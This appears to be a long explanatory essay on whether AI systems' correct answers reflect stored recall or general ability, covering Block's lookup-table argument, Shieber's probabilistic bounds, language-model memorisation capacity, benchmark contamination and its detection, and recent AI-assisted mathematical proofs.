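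4. Every round before that adds at least one group. There can be no more than 2n groups, so the splitting ends within 2n − 1 rounds.
5. If the machines' starting states are still in the same group, nothing will ever separate them.

For machines with two buttons and at most ten states, the tester has to try all 2^19 = 524,288 sequences of 19 presses, which a computer could do quickly. The tester also needs a way to restart the machine, or a supply of identical copies. With one machine and no reset, a single press might send it into a set of states it can never leave, so for that case Moore assumed the machine can get from any state to any other.

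This guarantee has little practical use for computers. A device with 300 bits of memory can be in 2^300 (about 2 × 10^90) different states, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so nobody could try all the sequences the theorem requires.

Even with unlimited time, a tester could not tell apart two machines that always behave the same way, such as the two that multiply two-digit numbers. The tester can work out the simplest machine with that behaviour by merging states that no input sequence can distinguish, but the machine being tested may be built quite differently. To learn more, the tester needs a fact about the machine besides its outputs, and the machine's size is a very useful one.

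### The size of a full recording

Block expected critics to object that nobody could build his conversation machine, and he estimated its size. He started from the psychologist George Miller's figure of about 10^30 grammatical English sentences of 20 words. He assumed, admittedly arbitrarily, that 10^15 of them make sense and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences. This gives (10^15)^100 = 10^1500 conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He added that a branching tree avoids much of the duplication in a list of whole conversations. If the tree holds one reply to each thing the judge might say, only the judge's 50 sentences multiply the possibilities, and the number of paths falls to 10^750, which is still far too many for anyone to build the machine.

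McDermott counted the strings a judge could type in a single turn of up to 500 characters. A keyboard with 95 usable characters allows about 7.3 × 10^988 strings of that length, nearly all of them gibberish. When he allowed only strings built from the 10,000 most common words, with a little room for names and punctuation, the count fell to about 3.3 × 10^367. He puts the volume of the observable universe at about 2 × 10^185 cubic Planck lengths, where the Planck length is the scale at which physicists expect ordinary ideas of distance to break down. A table with one entry for each of those cubes would be too small to cover every possible first turn by the judge.

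For an interview of 50 exchanges, McDermott raises 10^367 to the 50th power and gives the result as about 10^17,500. It should be about 10^18,350, because 367 × 50 is 18,350. The error doesn't affect his argument.

Block and McDermott also considered shortcuts. Suppose the judge gives the name Pradeep and later asks the machine to repeat it. A pure table needs separate branches for Pradeep, Fred, Michio and every other name, although the branches differ only in that one word. A program that saves the name in a memory slot can use a single branch for all of them. Block thought such shortcuts might make a machine like his feasible, especially if the conversation used Basic English, which has only 850 words, and if Aunt Bertha often failed to listen. McDermott does not allow them because, with enough of them, he says, the programmer is doing AI research and the result is no longer the trivial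 program Block set out to describe.

McDermott is right that the shortcuts change what the machine is, because each one makes it less like a recording and more like a reasoner. Saving a name, for example, replaces a vast number of stored replies with a rule that also works for names nobody listed.

### Random questions as a form of proof

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber used these sizes to defend the Turing test against Block. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) compares the test to an *interactive proof*, a method that computer scientists introduced in 1985. In an interactive proof, one party shows another that it has some knowledge or ability by answering randomly chosen questions. Correct answers make it overwhelmingly likely, but not certain, that the party has that knowledge or ability.

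In Shieber's example, Peter claims that two huge networks of dots and lines differ in structure, not just in how they are drawn. Victoria cannot check this herself. She secretly picks one of the networks, redraws it with its dots scrambled, and asks Peter which one it came from. If the structures differ, he can work out the answer. If they are the same, the drawing could have come from either, and he has to guess. His chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is 1 in 2^20, about one in a million.

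A Turing test has to establish a general ability, and Shieber uses a dartboard analogy to explain how it can. The board is black with a red region of unknown size. If you throw 100 darts at random and 75 land in the red, the red region very probably covers more than half the board. The board stands for all the questions anyone could ask, the red region for the ones the system can handle, and the darts for the questions in the test.

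Shieber credits a system with a general capacity if it would respond sensibly to more than half of all possible inputs. He sets the pass mark for the sample at three quarters. An incapable system might still pass because the tester happened to ask mostly questions it could handle, but the chance of that is limited.

1. An incapable system fails on at least half of all inputs. If the tester draws k questions independently, with every input equally likely each time, the expected number of failures is at least k/2.
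2. To score more than three quarters, the system must fail fewer than k/4 times, which is half the expected number.
3. The Chernoff bound, a standard result in probability, covers this case. If independent trials produce μ failures on average, the chance of fewer than (1 − δ)μ failures is less than exp(−μδ²/2).
4. Here μ = k/2 and δ = 1/2, so the chance is less than exp(−(k/2) × (1/4) ÷ 2) = exp(−k/16).

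For a capacity threshold t and a pass mark s, the same steps give the bound exp(−ck), where c = (s − t)² ÷ 2(1 − t). With t = 1/2 and s = 3/4, c is 1/16, so about eleven extra questions halve the bound.

With 100 questions, the bound is about 1 in 500. With 300, it is about 1 in 140 million. *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?* (Shieber, 2006), a short version of the argument, instead gives about 1 in 10^10 for 300 questions, and concludes that testing a population the size of all humanity should produce no false passes. The corrected bound would allow more than 50 false passes among eight billion incapable systems. Shieber's conclusion still holds because the Chernoff bound is very cautious here. With 300 questions, a system that can handle exactly half of all inputs has a true chance of passing below 10^−17. With 1,000 questions, the bound is about 7 × 10^−28, which agrees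 with Shieber's figure of 1 in 10^27.

Shieber's result is consistent with Moore's because Shieber accepts some chance of error and assumes that the system's ability stays the same. The bound covers unlucky sampling but not a system that changes, such as Moore's counting machine, which would pass a test of 300 questions and fail every question afterwards, however randomly the tester chose the questions.

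Random sampling also supports conclusions only about the set of questions the tester draws from. Testing a model on random ten-digit products gives good evidence about how it handles other ten-digit products but none about how it handles legal advice. Judges in a Turing test don't pick uniformly at random from everything a person could type, so the formula doesn't strictly apply to the test. Shieber replies that judges choose each question based on earlier answers, which can in theory make mistakes much rarer. This is plausible for a skilled judge who looks for weak spots, but the formula then no longer gives the chance of error.

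The tester must also keep the questions secret. Shieber describes the "cooked demo", in which a questioner asks only what the program's builders have prepared it to handle. An onlooker sees an impressive conversation and can't tell that the questions weren't random. A published transcript therefore proves much less to its readers than the conversation proved to the person who chose the questions. The same is true of a developer's test score, unless readers have reason to trust how the developer picked the questions.

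### How much conversation a table can hold

Sampling can show that a system has a general capacity, but Block's machine has that capacity too. To rule out the machine, Shieber adds a limit on storage. A conversation of b bits can distinguish 2^b possibilities, so a table with an entry for each one doubles in size with every extra bit. Covering only half of the possibilities halves the table, which makes room for just one more bit of conversation.

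Shieber then works out the largest table that could exist. He supposes that each cube with sides of about 10^−35 metres, roughly the Planck length, could store one bit, so a cubic metre could hold 10^105 bits. The part of the universe that could affect any one place has a volume of less than 10^79 cubic metres, so it could hold fewer than 10^184 bits. He raises this limit to 10^200 to be safe. Solving 2^b = 10^200 gives b ≈ 664, which he rounds to 670.

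English is so predictable that a typical letter carries only about one bit of information and a word about five. A table that filled the universe could therefore cover around 140 words, which is less than a minute of speech at about 200 words a minute. Even if the universe could hold 10^1200 bits, a thousand orders of magnitude more than Shieber allowed, the table would run out after about 800 words, or four minutes.

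In *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber (2014) also accounts for the time needed to fetch a reply. If the table were the size of the universe, a reply from the far side would take billions of years to arrive, even at the speed of light. If the machine can use only storage that a signal can reach during the conversation, the longest conversation it can sustain falls from about 37 seconds to 27. Work on gravity suggests that a region's surface area, not its volume, limits how much information it can hold, which lowers the limit to 18 seconds. These figures take only physical limits into account, not realistic technology. With a terabit in each cubic centimetre and a store one mile in radius, the machine would last 5.6 seconds, or about 19 words. Shieber's blog post *…“blockhead” argument…* gives the limit as "no more than a few seconds", which fits the 5.6-second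 figure better than the earlier ones.

The calculation depends on the judge being hard to predict. If a judge always picks an opening from the same list of 1,000, the choice carries about 10 bits, however long the openings are. An ordinary computer can store a reply to every one.

### Whether an impossible machine can refute a definition

Block had already answered the objection that his machine is too big. He was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and such a claim has to hold in every case that can be coherently described, including physically impossible ones. He also speculated that matter somewhere in the universe might be infinitely divisible, in which case the tapes could fit inside a human head. Shieber replies that the limit based on surface area applies however finely matter divides.

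Another way to defeat the table is to vary the length of the test, since the table's programmers have to know how long each conversation might last. But Block points out that nobody could pass a Turing test that lasted 500 years, so a definition of intelligence that required a test of unlimited length would exclude people.

Block's most important reply is to a critic who redefines intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly without an exponential explosion, in which every extra step of a task multiplies the resources it needs. Block says that this critic has accepted psychologism, since a limit on how much machinery a system may use is a rule about what goes on inside it. He also finds the new definition hard to state. If a system must avoid the explosion altogether, humans may not qualify, because our methods may work only on tasks short enough for a brain to manage. If it only has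 to postpone the explosion, a cleverly reduced version of his table might qualify.

Block also describes a machine that needs no enormous table. It starts with the position and speed of every particle in your body, calculates how they will move, and types whatever your fingers would type. It simulates a longer conversation by continuing to solve the same equations. Block thinks this machine isn't intelligent either, although he presents this as an opinion.

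In his 2014 paper, Shieber accepts that Block is right in principle and that passing a Turing test doesn't logically guarantee intelligence. But he claims that no machine of Block's kind will ever take a test, so a pass can show that a system isn't such a machine. He admits that some other argument against the test might succeed.

Block is right that a table that can't exist can still be a counterexample to a claim about what a word means, and Shieber is right that it gives no reason to suspect that an actual machine works that way. Shieber's weakest step is his premise that anything capable and compact enough is intelligent. He gives no independent argument for it, and anyone who shares Block's view of the particle machine will reject it. Block is also right that a system's size is a fact about its inside, but a tester can learn that fact from physics or a published specification without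 seeing how the system works. The tester can then use inputs and outputs, together with an upper limit on storage, to rule out one kind of internal processing.

*Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) discusses a related argument by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. People decide whether they are talking to a thinking being after a limited conversation, so a finite table could in principle produce everything a person would say in it. Nobody can therefore argue that computers as such are unable to pass the test. The main issue is how quickly the necessary resources grow as the conversation gets longer. Aaronson distinguishes *polynomial* growth, in which the resources rise like a fixed power of the length, from *exponential* growth, in which each extra step multiplies them.

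In multiplication, for example, adding a digit to both numbers makes the full table 100 times longer. But long multiplication needs one single-digit product for each pair of digits, so the work grows only with the square of the number of digits.

| Digits in each number | Entries in a full table | Bits needed for the answers | Single-digit products in long multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8,100 | 1.1 × 10^5 | 4 |
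| 5 | 8.1 × 10^9 | 2.8 × 10^11 | 25 |
| 6 | 8.1 × 10^11 | 3.2 × 10^13 | 36 |
| 10 | 8.1 × 10^19 | 5.4 × 10^21 | 100 |
| 20 | 8.1 × 10^39 | 1.1 × 10^42 | 400 |

Some philosophers infer from this that a compact program that held a good conversation would have to represent concepts, learn and reason, because nothing else could explain its small size. Aaronson finds the idea very interesting but is reluctant to use growth rates to separate systems that have minds from systems that don't. Someone testing for a recording doesn't need to settle that question, because a system that keeps working as the questions get longer, while its storage stays the same size, can't be storing an answer to each one.

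### The storage limit of a language model

A language model can store far less than the universe could. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured the capacity of GPT-style models by training them on random strings. Nothing in a random string helps to predict the rest of it, so a model that predicts one better than chance must have stored information about it. The researchers measured this information by calculating how many fewer bits were needed to encode the strings with the model's help. If a string takes 1,000 bits to encode without the model and 300 with it, the model has stored 700 bits. As they trained models on more strings, the total stored rose and then levelled off, and they took the highest value as the model's capacity.

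They found an average of 3.51 bits per parameter in models that used 16 bits to store each parameter. Using 32 bits raised the average only to 3.83. Individual models ranged from 2.86 to 4.23, and the headline figure is about 3.6.

Other measurements are lower. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of about 2 bits per parameter from models that learned made-up facts, and gives a range of 2 to 4. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the approach of Morris and colleagues to a different family of small models memorising random labels, and found about 0.78 bits per parameter. Capacity evidently depends on the model's design, its training and the kind of data. The models in Morris and colleagues' table of capacities also had fewer than seven million parameters, so applying their figure to the largest models means extrapolating a long way.

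None of this uncertainty matters here. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters can store about 4 × 10^12 bits. A table of all ten-digit products needs about 5 × 10^21, because there are 8.1 × 10^19 pairs of numbers and each answer takes up to 67 bits. The table is more than a billion times too big. Even without relying on an experimental estimate, we know that a trillion 16-bit weights contain only 1.6 × 10^13 bits, so the table would be over 300 million times too big even if the model could use every bit for storage.

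Suppose the model stored nothing but products of two ten-digit numbers. It would have room for about 54 billion answers. The chance that it had stored the answer to a random question would be about 1 in 1.5 billion, and the chance for all of three such questions would be about 3 in 10^28. Guessing wouldn't help much, since the answers have 19 or 20 digits. Three correct answers are therefore enough to rule out pure storage. Shieber needs hundreds of questions because he is ruling out systems that can handle almost half of all inputs, whereas this store covers less than a billionth of them.

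All the five-digit products would fit in less than a tenth of the model's measured capacity, so getting them right doesn't rule out that the model stored them. The six-digit table is about nine times too big to fit. Storing only one order of each product, since 47 × 86 equals 86 × 47, would nearly halve the table, but it still wouldn't fit. Longer numbers would give a tester a more comfortable margin.

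### What correct answers to random questions leave open

A system that doesn't store an answer to every question may still rely mostly on storage. One example is an old method of multiplying with a table of quarter-squares. The product of two numbers equals a quarter of the square of their sum minus a quarter of the square of their difference. For 47 and 86, the sum is 133 and the difference is 39, and the table gives 4,422.25 and 380.25 for these. Subtracting the second from the first gives the product, 4,042. Before electronic calculators, people could buy printed tables of quarter-squares and multiply large numbers with one addition, two subtractions and two look-ups.

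For ten-digit numbers, the table would need about 20 billion entries of up to 67 bits each, or 1.3 × 10^12 bits in total. That would fit in a trillion-parameter model and leave more than half its measured capacity free. The system would answer all 8.1 × 10^19 questions correctly, so no sample of them could distinguish it from one that does long multiplication. The system follows a general rule, but almost all of it is stored results.

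Longer numbers would expose a system that relies on a table of quarter-squares, because the table grows tenfold with each extra digit and would need about 2.7 × 10^22 bits for twenty-digit numbers. Once a system has answered a few ten-digit questions correctly, a tester therefore learns more by moving to twenty digits than by asking another thousand ten-digit questions. Success at twenty digits still shows only that the system has some compact method, which might be long multiplication, a collection of narrower rules or something nobody has thought of.

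A compact method may also be incomplete. Suppose a machine multiplies correctly except when the first number ends in five zeros, which is one case in every 100,000. A set of 300 random questions would miss the fault 99.7% of the time. If a fault affects a fraction q of all questions, the chance that k random questions miss it is (1 − q)^k. A tester who sees no errors in 300 random questions can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. That may be good enough for homework, but not for a system that will answer millions of questions. The failures may also be concentrated in one kind of case that matters a great deal to some users.

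The model may be passing each multiplication question to a calculator program and copying out the result. It would then multiply numbers of any length correctly, and limiting the model's own storage would not reveal this. Interactive proofs have the same weakness. Shieber describes a "mafia fraud", in which an impostor proves a false identity by passing the checker's questions to the real person and sending back that person's replies, so the questions test the real person instead of the impostor. To rule this out, the tester has to control what the model can connect to.

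Storing the table outside the model raises the same problem. At a terabit per cubic centimetre, the full table of ten-digit products would fill about 5,400 cubic metres, roughly a cube 18 metres wide. Nobody is likely to build it, but it is physically possible. The table for twenty-digit products would fill about a thousand times the volume of the Earth.

The capacity argument works only if there are far more possible questions than the system can store answers to. A benchmark is a short, fixed list. At five bits a word, 100-word answers to 10,000 questions take up about 5 million bits. A trillion-parameter model has room for the answers to more than 700,000 benchmarks of that size, so a perfect score on one is no evidence that the model didn't store the answers, unless the tester has some other reason to think it never saw them.

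## Ask questions whose answers the model cannot have stored

A large language model can easily store the answers to a typical benchmark, so its storage limit can't rule out recall. To learn much from a benchmark score, a tester has to find out whether the questions were in the training data, or ask questions whose answers could not have been in that data.

### How test questions get into the training data

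*Contamination* is the presence of test questions or answers, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. It can happen without cheating. Researchers put their benchmarks online for others to use, and other people quote the questions in papers, work through them in blog posts and translate them. Developers who gather web text in bulk collect all of this. Many questions were online before they were in any benchmark, because benchmark authors borrow from old exams, contests and software projects. Contamination can also enter during post-training, when a developer pays for practice problems that imitate a popular benchmark or has an older model write them. The older model may have memorised the originals.

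A model does not always recite its answer to a contaminated question. It may have seen the question once among trillions of training words and retained nothing, or seen it without its answer. Contamination makes recall possible, but the tester still needs evidence that recall happened.

### How people look for contamination

Anyone who has the training data can search it for the test questions. For GPT-3 in 2020, OpenAI looked for shared runs of 8 to 13 words. For GPT-4 in 2023, it took three random 50-character snippets from each question and looked for any of them. Such searches produce some false positives. The GPT-3 search flagged several reading tests whose passages, taken from the web, were in the training data but whose questions and answers were not.

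They also miss any copy that has been reworded. Suppose a test asks what 12 pencils cost if 3 cost 40 cents, and a web page asks for the price of a dozen when you can buy three for $0.40. The two share no long run of words, but the answer to both is $1.60. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) trained a model with 13 billion parameters on paraphrases and translations of test questions. It scored about as well as GPT-4, a far more capable model, and the usual overlap search detected no overlap.

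Yang and colleagues proposed a better search, in which a second language model compares each test question with the training passages closest to it in meaning. In some public training sets, they found copies of 8% to 18% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The search can catch paraphrases and translations, but someone has to decide how similar two problems must be to count as the same. It also needs the training data, which most leading developers don't release.

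Benchmark authors can mark their files so that developers can filter them out of training data. BIG-bench, a 2022 collection of more than 200 tasks, has a long random string in its files for this purpose. If a finished model can reproduce the string, it has probably seen some of those files. Despite the string, OpenAI disclosed in 2023 that parts of BIG-bench had accidentally got into GPT-4's training data, and left the benchmark out of its results. The filter also misses copies without the string, and people who post a question on a forum or translate it usually leave the string out.

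Outsiders can look for unusual confidence in the exact wording of a benchmark. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) uses the fact that the order of questions in a benchmark file is often arbitrary. A model that has never seen the file should not systematically favor the published order. In the simplest form of the test, the researcher compares the probabilities the model assigns to the published order and to 99 random shuffles. If the model has not seen the file, the published order has a 1 in 100 chance of ranking first. The method needs access to the model's probabilities, which many companies hide, and it fails if the questions appeared separately in the training data.

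Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks for Large Language Models*, tested for recall using only the models' replies. They hid one of the wrong options in multiple-choice questions from the benchmark MMLU and asked models to fill it in. ChatGPT supplied the exact missing text 52% of the time and GPT-4 57%. Knowing the subject helps you find the right answer, but it rarely tells you which wrong answers an examiner chose. Some wrong options follow a pattern, so a model can guess them without having seen the question, but rates this high are hard to explain without recall.

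All of these outside checks depend on the wording of the question. A model that learned a problem from a Chinese translation may show no special confidence in the English text and still have stored the answer. A clean result therefore shows that the model has not memorised this version of the question, but it gives very little evidence about whether the model has memorised other versions.

### Use the calendar

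Publication dates provide a check that does not depend on wording. If a model does much better on questions published before its training data ends than on equally hard ones published afterwards, stored answers are a likely reason. In 2023 the engineer Horace He gave GPT-4 some of the easiest problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests. It solved all ten from before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones. LiveCodeBench, a benchmark that began in 2024, made this comparison routine by recording every problem's release date. It reported that some DeepSeek models scored sharply lower on problems released after August 2023.

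Scores may also drop at the cut-off because contest organisers have made their problems harder from one year to the next. The cut-off is also blurred, because developers often add newer material in post-training. And a new exam can contain old questions. After the American Invitational Mathematics Examination of February 2025, the computer scientist Dimitris Papailiopoulos found close variants of several of its problems on web pages that had been up for years.

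Hard contests suffer less from this, because their organisers work to avoid known problems and the contestants would notice a repeat. At the 2025 world finals of the ICPC, the leading university programming contest, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems under the contest's time limit, 11 of them on the first submission and the hardest on the ninth. The best human team solved 11. Nobody had published solutions, so the system can't have retrieved them. But contest problems belong to families, and both the students and the system had practised on thousands of earlier ones.

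### Write a matching set

Someone who suspects that a particular benchmark has leaked can write a new one just like it and compare the scores. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. The original benchmark, GSM8k, consists of word problems that a good pupil can solve with a few steps of arithmetic. The researchers had to make several choices in building the new set, GSM1k:

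1. They had people write the 1,205 problems without help from language models, which might have reproduced problems from their own training data.
2. They matched the two sets on the number of steps, the size of the answers and the share of problems that people solved. Otherwise a lower score might only mean that the new problems were harder.
3. They kept the new set private, so that it would stay fresh.

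Some models scored lower on the new problems than on GSM8k, by up to 13 percentage points in the first version of the paper and up to 8 in the revised version. The Phi and Mistral families were among the worst affected. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8k tended to have larger drops, which suggests memorisation. But the leading models of the time showed little or no drop, and even the weaker models solved many problems they could not have seen.

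Small gaps mean little in a test of this size, because a model whose true accuracy is 80% on both sets will often show a difference of up to about three points by chance. The comparison also stops being informative once a model answers nearly every problem correctly. The best models were close to that point in 2024, and grade-school arithmetic no longer separates current ones. The same design would work with harder problems, but few people can write them, and checking that two sets are equally hard takes a lot more work.

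### Generate questions at random

A computer can generate any number of new questions, but the designer has to choose a family of tasks, a way of sampling from it and a simple baseline method to compare with the model. Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama (2025) made these choices unusually explicit in *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning*. They randomly sampled artificial "languages", each defined by a three-state machine that reads strings of the letters a, b and c and accepts some of them. One machine treats the letters as 0, 1 and 2 and decides whether to accept a string based on the remainder when their sum is divided by 3.

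In one task, the model saw 30 ten-letter strings that the machine accepts and had to complete a new string so that the machine would accept it too. In the other, it saw a string with a 1 or 0 after each letter to show whether the machine would accept the string so far, and had to predict the last digit. If the machine accepts strings with an even number of a's, "abca" becomes a0b0c0a1. Two simple programs served as baselines for the language models. A pattern matcher looked at the last few characters, found where the same run had appeared earlier and copied what had followed it. A brute-force program tried every three-state machine that fitted the examples.

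| System | Completing a string | Predicting the digit |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 100% | 96.4% |
| Pattern matcher (up to six characters) | 91.7% | 93.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, no explanation | 82.8% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, no explanation | 77.9% | 83.6% |
| GPT-5, with the most helpful explanation | 87.5% | 96.7% |

Without an explanation of the task, every language model did worse than the pattern matcher. When told that a three-state machine produced the digits, GPT-5 did as well as brute force, so it could apply such a rule but had not worked out what kind of rule to look for. Gupta and colleagues' conclusion that language models cannot generalise to entirely novel language tasks is therefore too strong. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

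The study also shows why a model's score on fresh questions should be compared with that of a simple method. The pattern matcher had nothing stored and no information about three-state machines, yet it was right more than 90% of the time. If the researchers had reported only that a model scored 90% on languages that were new to it, readers might have concluded that it had worked out the rules.

Drawing a language at random doesn't guarantee a new question. There are only 78,786 languages of this kind, as the researchers point out, and a list of them all would take up less than two million bits. But a language that accepts half of all ten-letter strings allows about 10^134 different lists of 30 examples, so no model can have stored the answer to each list. Even a model that had stored every language would still have to work out which one the examples came from.

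A model's answer is sometimes too precise to have been worked out from the information it was given, which suggests recall. In *Reasoning or Recall?*, a study from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, researchers gave four models tables of values from functions without showing the formulas. The models had to predict other values, estimate the area under the function and find its lowest point, without running code. The functions were standard test cases whose details are often published. The minimum of the widely used Branin function, for example, is 0.397887. A few scattered values can't determine an answer to that many decimal places, but some of the models' answers were correct to several. When the researchers made up a new function, the models stopped giving such precise answers.

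A single made-up function is a weak control, because it might differ from the standard ones in other ways. But the reasoning behind the test is good. Most contamination checks test whether a model does worse on new questions, while this one tests whether the model knows something it could not have learned from the information it was given.

### Keep the puzzles secret

François Chollet, then at Google, introduced the first ARC-AGI test in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The designers avoid puzzles that depend on facts a solver could look up, use a different rule for each puzzle and keep part of the set unpublished. GPT-4o scored about 5%. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with much more computing power.

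ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaced the grids with small games without instructions. The player has to discover what the controls do and what the goal is, and scores higher by using fewer actions. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, people could solve all the games, while the leading models scored below 1% at launch. About six months later, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 Astra* that its model of the same name had scored 99.9%. The foundation's Greg Kamradt said that Astra had beaten the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of levels and had become better at learning how to solve unfamiliar environments.

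Secret puzzles rule out stored solutions only if they stay secret. To test a commercial model, the foundation usually has to send puzzles to the developer's computers, which is why it calls some of its sets "semi-private". Developers can also practise on the published puzzles, as OpenAI did when it trained o3 on most of the public training set for the first test. Such practice undermines the test less than it may seem to, because a player who has practised on many strange games still has to work out a new one. It does limit what can be inferred from the score about tasks that look nothing like a game.

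### A test that wore out

SWE-bench Verified shows what happens to a good test that stays public. It consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, all checked by humans. The model receives the code and a bug report, and must change the code so that it passes tests the model hasn't seen. When OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, it was one of the more realistic measures of programming ability. But the projects and their programmers' fixes are public.

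In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI explained its decision to stop using the benchmark. Every leading model it examined could reproduce the original fix, or details of the problem statement, for at least some tasks. OpenAI had also audited 138 problems that its o3 model often failed, and found that the tests for 59.4% of them rejected working solutions. For example, some tests required a function name that the problem statement never mentioned.

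The two faults make each other worse. A programmer who solves such a problem correctly but picks another name will fail, while a model that remembers the original correction will pass. So near the top of the scale, a higher score could partly reflect better recall. The faults can also hide ability. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts re-marked models' answers by hand and found broken grading in leading physics benchmarks. Once they corrected it, the models scored close to the maximum.

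### Ask what nobody knows

A model is least likely to have stored the answer to an open problem in mathematics, because no one has an answer that could leak into its training data. The tester doesn't need an answer key, because mathematicians or a computer can check the model's proof. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems proved several results that experts had failed to prove for decades.

One of them concerns 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether a list contains three numbers that add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers. Computer scientists had assumed that no method could lower the exponent, and they based many other results on that assumption. In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) lower it to 1.9992, and they lower the exponent for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network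 from 3 to 2.9995. They credit Anthropic's Claude with discovering the algorithm, and say they then simplified, strengthened and extended it.

No model could have retrieved this algorithm, because it didn't exist yet, though its parts did. In 1982, Don Coppersmith published a way of multiplying long, thin tables of numbers, building on an algebraic identity that Arnold Schönhage had found a year earlier. The new algorithm runs only the parts of Coppersmith's method that contribute to the entries it needs. *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes it as a modification of known techniques.

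Even if Claude only recombined what it had read, it had to notice that an older identity of Schönhage's had the right properties and then prove that the savings were large enough. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had themselves tried similar approaches with a better-known identity, without success. Much of what mathematicians do would count as recombination in the same sense. So would long multiplication, which combines memorised products, and we don't call its result a recitation.

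The AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is harder for a sceptic to explain as recitation. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving a large class of problems for which nobody expects a fast method. OpenAI released the proof on 6 October 2026, along with a version for Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, thinks the proof uses a completely new construction.

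The Riemann hypothesis, which describes how the prime numbers are distributed, had been open since 1859. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had made with Claude, written as 17 million lines of Lean code. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes how volunteers checked it within a day. They confirmed that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis, that the code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and that several independent programs accept the proof.

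These checks show that the proof is correct, but not how much of the work the model did. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta report that Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated attempts, whereas most of the 377 results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. When an expert chooses which attempts to pursue, the expert does some of the reasoning.

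Large-scale search could also account for part of the success. A system can generate many attempts and let a checker reject the bad ones. Blind search isn't enough, because a proof of 100 steps with ten choices at each has 10^100 possible paths. The system has to pick out the promising ones, and picking well is a large part of what people mean by reasoning in mathematics. Still, a system that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts is much less useful to someone who can't check its answers.

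Discoveries are also a poor guide to how often a system succeeds, because companies announce the problems their models solved and rarely say how many they tried. Shieber's bound on false passes requires questions drawn at random, and a list of successes is not a random sample. We also can't infer from a great proof how the same model handles an ordinary request.

### Unpublished calculations

Choosing new questions before anyone sees the answers avoids the problem of selective announcements. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked physicists for research calculations whose answers were easy to check, hard to guess and absent from the literature. Some contributors used unpublished notes, but more changed a problem from a recent paper so that the old answer no longer helped. The researchers kept problems that AI could solve because they wanted a representative set,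 not one selected to make AI fail. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less.

GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems with web search and 46 without it. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 solved 46 either way. The researchers infer that the models have memorised much of the physics literature, because several problems depend on formulas and notation that a person would have to look up. The models therefore recalled much of what they needed and worked out how to use it.

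One problem shows the difference between recalling a method and adapting it. It concerns a black hole in four-dimensional spacetime. A published paper treats the five-dimensional version, so the solver has to adapt the equations to four dimensions and solve them numerically. Two weaker models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, found the paper and used its formulas unchanged, while Astra got the right answer.

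The researchers can't rule out a leak, because some contributors had used AI tools to solve their own problems. But several of Astra's answers that the researchers first marked wrong turned out to be right, and the errors were in the experts' solutions. If Astra had been repeating a leaked copy of those solutions, it would have repeated the errors too. This is good evidence that Astra didn't recite leaked solutions to those problems, but it doesn't apply to the rest.

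The score also has limits. Chandra and colleagues ran each model only once in each condition. Even if the 50 problems were a random sample of similar calculations, one failure would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 9%. They call the problems "turn-the-crank" problems, in which a physicist applies known techniques to extend an existing result. Astra's performance is strong evidence that it can carry out such calculations on new cases, but much weaker evidence of how well it can choose which questions to ask, which the researchers think current systems do poorly.

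### Show that the answer was unavailable

If someone had already proved the Riemann hypothesis, everyone would have heard about it, but with less famous questions it can be very hard to show that nobody had the answer. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from the collection left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-5 had actually found existing solutions, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* recounts. A website had listed the problems as open, which meant only that its editor didn't know of a solution.

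Anyone could settle that case by reading the older papers, but a dispute in biology has been harder to resolve. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Its layout resembles that of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for editing genes. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) describes a search by about 950 Claude agents and quotes the company's statement that they had "only high-level direction from our scientists". The enzymes' function was still unknown.

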